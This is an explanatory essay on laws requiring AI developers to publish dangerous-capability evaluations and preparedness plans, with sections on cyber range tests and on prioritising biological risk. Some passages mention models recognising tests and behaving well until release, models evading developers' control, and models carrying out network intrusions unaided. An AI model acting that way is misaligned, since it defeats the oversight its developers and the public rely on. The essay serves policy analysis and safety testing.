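# Requiring AI developers to publish dangerous-capability evaluations and preparedness plans for cyber and biological risk

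## What dangerous-capability evaluations and preparedness plans are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. A preparedness plan is a developer's written commitment on which dangers it tests for, what results count as dangerous, and what it will do if it finds them. Both concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which most laws define by the amount of computation used to train them. For years developers published these documents voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the subject, and the European Union has its own rules.

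Laws and companies use several names for a preparedness plan, including frontier AI framework, safety and security protocol, and responsible scaling policy. Companies publish the test results in an evaluation report, which they call a system card or model card. California calls it a transparency report, and the EU's Code of Practice calls it a Model Report.

Dangerous-capability evaluations and preparedness plans are of little use without each other. A regulator can't act on a report that a model scored 15 percent on a hacking test until someone has decided which scores are dangerous. And a promise to add protections "if the model becomes dangerous" doesn't commit the developer to anything unless a test could show that the model is dangerous. The two are linked by a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the plan calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures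 that lower the risk from a capable model, such as refusals, misuse filters, restricted access and protection against theft.

### One model, from threat scenario to published report

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. The developer's preparedness plan starts from threat scenarios, each naming a kind of attacker, a harm and the obstacle that currently stops the attacker. In one scenario, a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills wants to shut down a hospital network but cannot get past its defenses. The developer uses the scenario to decide what to test. If the gang lacks the skill to break in, a quiz on computer-security facts measures the wrong thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, similarly warns that multiple-choice exams written for people can be a poor proxy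 for what a model does in use.

The developer builds 20 practice networks, sealed off from the internet, and gives Larch software tools and ten attempts at each. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and test results depend heavily on it. Larch breaks into three of the 20 networks, each time on only one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate on each of those three is one in ten, a developer that allowed a single attempt per network would have had a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of seeing it fail on all three, and might well have reported that the model was harmless. Because a model can fail at something it is able to do, a failure proves much less than a success. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect that they are being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

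The developer then compares the results with the threshold. Larch's plan, written before the tests, sets the threshold at one unaided intrusion into any network with the defenses of a mid-sized hospital, and Larch exceeds it. If the plan had said "most networks", the same three successes would have left the model below the threshold, so a threshold's wording and date matter as much as the score. The developer may also want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. Bommasani and colleagues urge policymakers to focus on this marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what search engines and other earlier technology already allow.

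When the model crosses the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards listed in its plan. It adds filters that block requests for help with intrusion and tightens security around the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could run without any filters. It then pays outside testers to try to get past the filters, and they succeed too often. A good plan specifies in advance what happens in that case. Under Larch's plan, the model can't be released publicly yet, so for six weeks only vetted hospital security teams can use it while engineers repair the filters. The testers try again and mostly fail, and a committee approves general release.

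The evaluation report then gives the tests, the number of attempts, the results, the threshold, the safeguards and the decision. It leaves out how the three intrusions worked because those details would be an information hazard, which is true information that would help someone cause harm if it were published.

Real cases follow the same order, but with vaguer thresholds. In February 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need a stricter set of safeguards. Its plan reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By May it had added safeguards to that model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out the need for them, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro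 passed an early-warning level that Google had set below its threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. To their credit, all three companies acted on, or at least announced, results that fell short of clearly crossing a threshold. But a phrase like "significantly help" leaves a developer much room to decide whether its model has crossed one.

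### Why a government would require publication

Even if companies already publish voluntarily, the argument for a legal requirement begins with their control over what outsiders learn. A developer tests an unreleased model on its own computers, so outsiders do not learn the result, or even that there was a test, unless the developer discloses it. The developer also collects the revenue from a release, while much of the damage from a disabled hospital or an outbreak would fall on people who never bought the product.

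Bommasani and colleagues support the point with the histories of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Litigation eventually forced the companies to release their internal evidence, and the 1998 settlement cost them an estimated 200 to 240 billion dollars over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil similarly called projections of future warming speculative in public, while its own researchers modeled that warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, published an optimistic booklet on fossil fuels, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could halt world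 economic growth.

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the motives in these cases to AI companies, and some of their own evidence weighs against the comparison. Much of their case that biological and cyber risks were growing in early 2025 rests on documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published without any law requiring it. Tobacco companies did nothing comparable. The histories do show that a company can delay regulation for decades when it alone holds the evidence and profits from doubt about it. In 2025, how well the public could see AI risk depended on how candid a few firms were, and nothing obliged them to stay candid.

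Voluntary promises have the same weakness. On September 30, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, covering internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball also relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. A publication duty is meant to bring out this kind of information earlier, and without a leak. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White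 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the self-regulatory pact as in many ways a positive step but grants that it leaves questions of frontier governance open. Self-regulation is attractive because a company can revise its tests much faster than a legislature can revise a statute. That flexibility is a good reason to keep test methods out of legislation, but a weaker reason to leave publication optional, because a law can require developers to publish their plans and results without dictating the tests. The burden on firms that already publish them is fairly light. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says much of the California statute codifies practices that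 major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic endorsed the bill on roughly those grounds.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

A harder objection is that the risks are uncertain, so a rule written now may be the wrong one. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this problem using the term "evidence dilemma" from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on little evidence may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for proof could leave them too late to prepare for a jump in AI abilities.

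Bommasani and colleagues propose that California choose rules that produce evidence, an approach they call "trust but verify". Because developers know their models best, the state would trust them to design their own tests and precautions but require them to disclose what they did. Verification would come from outside evaluators, employees legally protected when they report problems, and a system for reporting incidents after release. The rules would create some paperwork for companies even if the dangers prove small, but would give the state a record to legislate from if they prove large. Bommasani and colleagues do not endorse any particular bill.

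Bommasani and colleagues concede that disclosure alone is not enough, because tobacco companies confused the public even when good evidence had been published. Brookings warns that the reports could drift toward boilerplate. The scheme therefore depends on outside evaluation, the part legislators have been least willing to adopt. Under California's final law, outside evaluation is optional, and developers need only disclose whether they used it.

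Recent events have weakened one side of the dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is carrying out its law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe risks that were hypothetical a year earlier as "serious, documented concerns". Their examples are models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and models that got into outside databases without permission. Both are cyber incidents, so they do much less to settle the argument over biological risk.

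### From pledges to statutes

The first American rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the federal government, but not to the public. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a later president could end it, and the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, in January 2025, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

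Days after Biden signed the order, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments jointly acknowledged that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to publish plans with thresholds for severe risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, counts 20 signatories and places the Seoul commitments among the lightest. The companies probably negotiated the wording in the weeks before the summit.

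California tried to go much further with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put duties on developers, firms that rent out computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened the experts who wrote the California Report, published in June 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to implement their recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor".

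CSIS finds that across the United States, the most burdensome bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. All nine texts in its comparison call for developers to assess a model's risks, reduce them, write a plan and publish it, at least in redacted form. Companies drafted the first plans and the laws then borrowed from them, so this agreement is less significant than it may seem.

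The main instruments now stand as follows:

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in its final form on March 27, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
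- Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its plan and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
- The EU AI Act has been in force since August 1, 2024; its Code of Practice is a voluntary text that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply.
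- Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up voluntary federal testing and remains in effect.

The executive order differs from the others. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, but no equivalent for biology. Developers may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, and it does not require anyone to publish results. Officials finalized the testing framework in August 2026 but did not make it public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework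 covered.

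## Why cyber and biological capability come first

When California's legislators passed SB 53, they recorded a concern that advanced AI could bring catastrophe through "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The phrase comes from the findings at the head of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the act. They did not explain why they chose those dangers over others. Anyone drafting a similar law needs an explanation, because each added domain costs developers specialist staff and months of testing. Five tests help to sort the candidates:

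1. A few people could do very large harm. Courts and police can deal with small harms afterwards, but nobody can undo an epidemic.
2. Lack of skill is a real obstacle to those people, and AI can supply the skill. A model adds little if what attackers lack is money or material.
3. Developers can test for the ability before they release the model.
4. Developers can tie safeguards to the result. Otherwise the result informs the public without protecting anyone.
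5. The government knows things that developers don't, such as what hostile groups are attempting. That gives it a reason to take part in the testing.

### Cyber and biology against the five tests

The fullest official case for cyber is the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. The Board's main worry is that there will be too little time to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. When a researcher finds a flaw in widely used software, the maker often gets 90 days to repair it before the flaw becomes public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the Board says the newest models need minutes or hours. Models are also likely to find more flaws, so more repairs will arrive at once,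 and banks test each repair before installing it. A bank with too many urgent repairs must either stay exposed or test less and risk causing an outage. Because banks share software and suppliers, many could face that choice in the same week.

If the Board is right, a small group could do very large harm, and models can now supply the skill it used to lack. The ability is also fairly easy to test, since a model either gets into a sealed practice network or doesn't. Developers can then base safeguards on the result. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, when, according to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of flaws across major operating systems by itself. Intelligence agencies may also know which flaws foreign hackers already have, so Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have crossed the order's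 cyber threshold.

The size of the harm is the uncertain part of the case for cyber. The Board cites no AI-driven attack that has yet destabilized the financial system, so the systemic failure it warns of remains a forecast.

The strongest reason to prioritize biological risk is the potential scale of harm, since a pathogen that spreads from person to person can do far more damage than the attacker's resources would suggest. Some historical evidence also suggests that a lack of skill holds attackers back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s but still failed to make an effective biological weapon. It used sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The fear is that an AI model could provide the expert advice such a group lacks.

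Biological capability is harder to test, because no developer can lawfully make a weapon to find out whether a model's advice was good. Testers have to rely on written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and expert judgment. Safeguards are easier, because filters can target a narrow range of requests that most users never make. Governments know far more than developers about past weapons programs and about who is trying to start one, and much of that knowledge is classified.

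There is less evidence that current models provide dangerous help in biology than in cyber. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 warnings about biology described dangers they expected or could not rule out. Biology is therefore a priority mainly because its worst case is so severe.

### How the two dangers differ

Cyberattacks happen every day, and victims often notice them quickly. Defenders can repair the flaw an attack used, which protects everyone who installs the repair. A model that can find a flaw for a thief can also find it for the software's owner. A biological attack is rare, but it may spread by itself and go unrecognized until many people are ill. Countermeasures are also slow to develop. Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, yet about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorization of a vaccine tested in large trials.

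A hypothetical example shows why this matters for a law. Suppose 1,000 people would carry out a biological attack if they could, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. If a model doubles each person's chance, the expected number rises to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If each attack kills 100,000 people, the model adds 10,000 expected deaths a year.

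People might not notice if the rate of attacks doubled, because the chance of a year with no attack would fall only from about 90 percent to about 82 percent. Even at the doubled rate, there would be a 37 percent chance of five years without an attack. A government that waits for incidents before it acts would learn almost nothing about the increased risk in that time, and its first evidence might be an epidemic. Tests before release are close to the only early evidence it can get.

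Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into companies, that 5 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim 1 million dollars. The yearly loss is 10,000 × 0.05 × 1 million = 500 million dollars. If a model doubles the success rate, it adds another 500 million dollars a year. Break-ins rise from about 42 a month to about 83, and insurers would see the change within weeks. But the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than 1 billion dollars of damage. Each of these break-ins costs a thousandth of that sum, so a developer could leave all of the losses out of its catastrophic-risk assessment, including those the model added.

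But if one flaw in shared software lets the attackers into 2,000 companies at once, the damage counts as 2 billion dollars, provided that a court treats the episode as one incident, a term SB 53 does not define. The European Systemic Risk Board fears this kind of event.

The real numbers are unknown, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely severe AI harms are, but the structure of the example doesn't depend on the real numbers. Rules for biology have to rely mostly on what developers find before release. For cyber, incident reports can correct a bad forecast fairly soon, and telling defenders about a flaw quickly is about as useful as the forecast.

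### The other candidates

Chemical weapons resemble biological ones in most respects. A small group can use them, and expert advice could help it do so. But a chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, so the amount the group can make and deliver limits the harm. Legislators usually put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, which is convenient but hides large differences between them.

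A nuclear weapon could do the most harm, but a would-be builder's main problem is getting the fissile material, which a model can't supply. The government's knowledge advantage over developers is also greatest for nuclear weapons. The most sensitive facts are secret, so a developer working alone can hardly tell a dangerous answer from a merely plausible one. Radiological devices, which scatter radioactive material, need less expertise but would usually kill far fewer people.

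Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user and evades their attempts to stop it. The tests fit this risk badly because they assume a human attacker, and there may be no malicious person whose skill matters. A model that recognizes a test may also behave well until release. Governments have no secret experience with loss of control to draw on. These problems do not show that the danger is small.

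Automated AI research, in which a model works on improving AI, is an unusual case. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may need to restrain systems that are not dangerous in themselves, because such systems may develop catastrophically dangerous successors. It adds that the incentive to build these systems may be especially strong because their danger is less apparent. A developer can test a model's ability to do AI research quite well by giving it research tasks. But the developer is also the most likely user, so a safeguard that applies only at public release comes too late. The developer also knows more about the subject than any government does.

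Mass manipulation, the use of AI to shift the beliefs or behavior of large numbers of people, is the weakest candidate for priority. Its harm consists of many small effects that depend on the audience and are hard to measure in a laboratory. It would be hard to filter out without also blocking ordinary advertising and campaigning. Letting a government decide which persuasion is harmful is also risky.

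Side by side, the domains come out roughly as follows:

| Domain | Few people, very large harm | Skill is the obstacle | Testable before release | Safeguards can follow | Government knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Possible, through shared software | Yes | Well | Yes, at some cost to defenders | Yes |
| Biological | Yes | In large part | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical | Yes, but no spread | In part | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
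| Nuclear and radiological | Nuclear yes, radiological seldom | Less than material | Poorly without secret facts | Yes | Much more |
| Loss of control | Yes, even with no attacker | Does not apply | Poorly | In part | No |
| Automated AI research | Indirectly | Yes | Well | Only if they cover internal use | No |
| Mass manipulation | Mostly small, scattered effects | Weakly | Poorly | With difficulty | Seldom |

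### Which dangers the rules name

Lawmakers have drawn the line in different places:

| Rules | Dangers named | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks that the developer identifies | Voluntary way to comply with a binding act |
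| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nearly thirty risks, including CBRN and missile weapons, loss of control, and effects on jobs | Guidance |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Voluntary for developers |

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two. CSIS finds that every American bill in its comparison covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and that SB 53 was the first to add loss of control. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. If hackers wiped 5 billion dollars off a bank's market value but destroyed only 200 million dollars of property, the attack would fall below the property-damage threshold.

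A bill that copied this definition would treat biology and cyber differently. A model meets the biology condition if it gives a person expert-level assistance, but it meets the cyber condition only if it carries out the attack itself, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that used a model to attack a hospital network and approved each step would arguably fall outside the definition, however many patients died. That seems a serious gap. The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to hand models the more technical and laborious parts of an operation, which leaves people in charge of the rest. Removing the oversight condition for cyberattacks would close the gap, and the 50-person and 1-billion-dollar thresholds would still exclude minor hacking.

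According to CSET (2025), the EU Code requires developers to always assess the four specified risks and to write scenarios for how each could arise. They must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas they must consider: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, with examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. The EU also sets no 50-person minimum for a serious incident, which CSIS says includes serious harm to one person, to property or to the environment. This broader approach covers more risks, but it also gives developers more discretion over which of the unlisted ones to take seriously.

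China released its upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as non-binding but say it could preview binding standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes its three classes of risk: those inherent in the technology, those from its application, and indirect effects on society. The framework lists nearly thirty risks, but Sheehan and Singer say their order of priority is an open question. They add that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they doubt that this will change. That record is a reason for caution about broad categories such as manipulation, which a government can apply to any speech it dislikes.

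Executive Order 14409, by contrast, measures only cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a federal move from AI safety toward AI security. The timing also helps explain its scope. CSIS reports that the administration's concern rose sharply after the release of Mythos in April, and the president signed the order in June. Legislating after a visible shock can work for cyber, where shocks come early and are often survivable, but it is a poor method for biology because the first clear signal might be a catastrophe.

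Federal testing covers somewhat more than the order does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers, also looks at biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the Congressional Research Service observes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

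### Objections to the choice

Critics of the focus on weapons often argue that the information is already public. Legislators have partly accepted this. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 records an amendment that exempts risks from information available elsewhere, and the final text excludes anything "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. But a model that draws on a hundred scattered papers to explain why a particular attempt failed is not providing information in a form similar to the papers. The objection is therefore a good one against tests that ask a model for textbook facts, but it doesn't rule out tests that measure practical help.

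The concern in China's framework is weapons-related knowledge itself. According to China Daily, the framework's reasoning is that models often learn from broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge related to weapons. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework also warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data does little to prevent this, because the model retrieves the documents after training.

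Others hold that laboratory skill is the real barrier in biology and that no chatbot can teach it. They have some evidence, including a 2026 trial in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices' completion of a core set of laboratory tasks. Newer models are a good deal more capable, and a result for novices is weak evidence about people who already have some training. Even if laboratory skill does stop most attackers, the risk would be smaller but would not disappear. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attackers in the example can never succeed because they lack this skill, whatever a model tells them, and that the other 100 keep their 0.01 percent chance. Doubling that chance adds 0.01 attacks a year instead of 0.1. At 100,000 deaths per attack, the model still adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. It is sensible to measure uplift in realistic conditions and set the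 threshold by the results, so that developers don't restrict biology help based on exam scores alone.

The complaint that cyber rules hamper defenders is stronger. A security team checking its own network sends a model many of the same requests as an attacker, and a crude filter blocks both. Restricting access does similar harm. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. Thirteen days later, the European Systemic Risk Board called for measures to secure "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU. It warned that limiting the models to some kinds of institution or some countries would help fragment the EU's single market in finance.

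A duty to test and publish doesn't block anyone's access, though. Any loss of access comes from the safeguards that follow, and developers can design those to favor defenders, for example by admitting them before the general public. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Releasing a model to everyone at once may help attackers more than defenders. The Board expects attackers to gain more in the short to medium term, because banks have to keep their systems running and obey regulations while they adapt. That supports giving defenders access first, but not keeping the list of trusted users short for long.

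The last complaint is that a focus on cyber and biology crowds out both everyday harms and loss of control. The complaint is right about everyday harms. The small break-ins totaling 500 million dollars fall outside the state definitions, and Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left AI's effects on jobs and the environment out of their report. But everyday harms happen often enough for people to count them, sue over them and pass separate laws on them. Adding them to a catastrophic-risk law would also give more work to a system that was barely doing its main job in 2025. CSIS cites that year's AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

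That reply is weaker for loss of control, because no older body of law covers it. Loss of control does badly on the five tests largely because the science of testing for it is immature, and leaving it out of the law would give developers less reason to improve that science. California's SB 53 takes a reasonable approach. It lists evasion of control as one of three routes to catastrophe, and it requires large developers to cover risks from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The provision on internal use also gives regulators some view of automated AI research, though SB 53 does not name that as a danger. A new law could name it and require developers to report which tests they tried and how far they trust the results.

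## How cyber capability is evaluated

A cyber evaluation usually produces a percentage, which readers can't interpret without knowing the testers' choices. Testers choose an attacker and a target, pick tasks to represent them, give the model tools and time, count its successes, and compare the count with a threshold. Two competent teams can choose differently and get very different scores for the same model.

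### The attacker and the target

Most published results come from tests in which the model works alone. These tests fit the case of a criminal with little training who wants to get into a neglected office network, since he can't correct the model's mistakes and needs it to run the whole operation. They probably understate the danger from an intelligence agency looking for a flaw in a popular browser. The agency already employs experts who would step in whenever the model got stuck, so even a model that only sped up part of their work would be dangerous.

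OpenAI's top cyber threshold, called Critical, depends on how well protected the target is. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one whose owner has followed good security practice, so even a hundred break-ins to neglected networks would be weak evidence that a model meets this definition.

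### The ladder of tasks

Testers have had to build harder tasks as models solved the easier ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their cyber ability since 2023. It first questioned models in chat, then gave them puzzles and later built simulated networks, as it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

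Knowledge questions are quick and inexpensive to run. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to be a capable hacker, so the questions were useful for ruling out danger when models were weak. But a good score is very weak evidence of practical skill.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is automatic because it only requires checking whether the model returned the right text. AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four difficulty tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-tier task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

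In later AISI results reported by Digital Watch, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent on expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent. Comparing the April figure for Mythos with the later figure for GPT-5.5 would rank the two models in the wrong order. Scores are only comparable when they come from the same tasks under the same conditions. Even then, capture-the-flag scores have limited meaning, because each puzzle is built to have a solution and tests one skill, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines.

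Tests on real software come closer to what attackers do, but they measure two different abilities. One is turning a known flaw into a working attack, or exploit. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures this with 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The testers give the model the flaw and credit it for each milestone it reaches on the way to full control of the program.

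In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average. K3 did so in none, so its score came entirely from partial progress.

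The other ability is finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on planted and genuine flaws, as described in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw and zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. One flaw is a very small sample, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust any test that relies on planted flaws.

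Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, runs a larger test of this kind called FrontierCyber. It gives a model current commercial software or hardware, with no planted flaw, and an objective that testers can verify. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 30 percent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did no better on the easy challenges than the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what models find difficult. Still, Astra's gain over Sol is large, and neither model could have been trained on an answer key.

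The hardest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and 32 steps from first access to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

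AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberate route in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

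The main range results of 2026 are these:

| Model | Published | The Last Ones | Harder range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | Cooling Tower: not solved | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 2 of 10 | Cooling Tower: not solved | Digital Watch |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 | Shah |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | None reported | UK AISI and CAISI |
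| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None reported | Zero Energy: failed every attempt | Constantin |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | None reported | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 finished runs | Constantin |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | None reported | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | Constantin |

Success on a range is the best available evidence that a model can run an attack from beginning to end. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed at a step unrelated to the one testers care about. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

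### Getting the model's best performance

Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so they have to try at least as hard as the attacker would. They usually begin by switching off the filters and refusals, as AISI did for the Astra models and as UK AISI and CAISI did for the US models they compared with K3. The scores therefore measure what someone could do after stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards. The ordinary public version would score lower.

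Results also depend on the software around the model, often called an agent scaffold or harness, which lets the model run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. Booz Allen found that inexpensive scaffolds were enough to overturn its ranking of which models were most dangerous. A capability score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, and an attacker could use a better scaffold than the developer did.

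Results also depend on the time and money spent on each attempt. On The Last Ones, AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. Its three successes in ten attempts are therefore a lower bound on its ability.

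A developer with a small testing budget could easily miss an ability that a criminal could afford to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and its fastest one cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429 and 42.6 hours. If the testers had stopped every run after $100 or ten hours, they would have recorded most of these successes as failures and might have called Zero Energy a difficult range.

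### Counting attempts

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a task in one attempt. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is about 88 percent. With five attempts, it is about 41 percent. An honest developer could therefore report the same ability as 10, 41 or 88 percent, depending on the number of attempts, and readers can't interpret the result unless the report states that number.

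The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often false. One model might succeed in a tenth of its attempts at each of ten tasks, while another always solves one task and never solves the other nine. Both average 10 percent, but after 20 attempts at each task, the first will probably have solved about nine of the ten and the second only one. Readers need the results for each task to distinguish these models.

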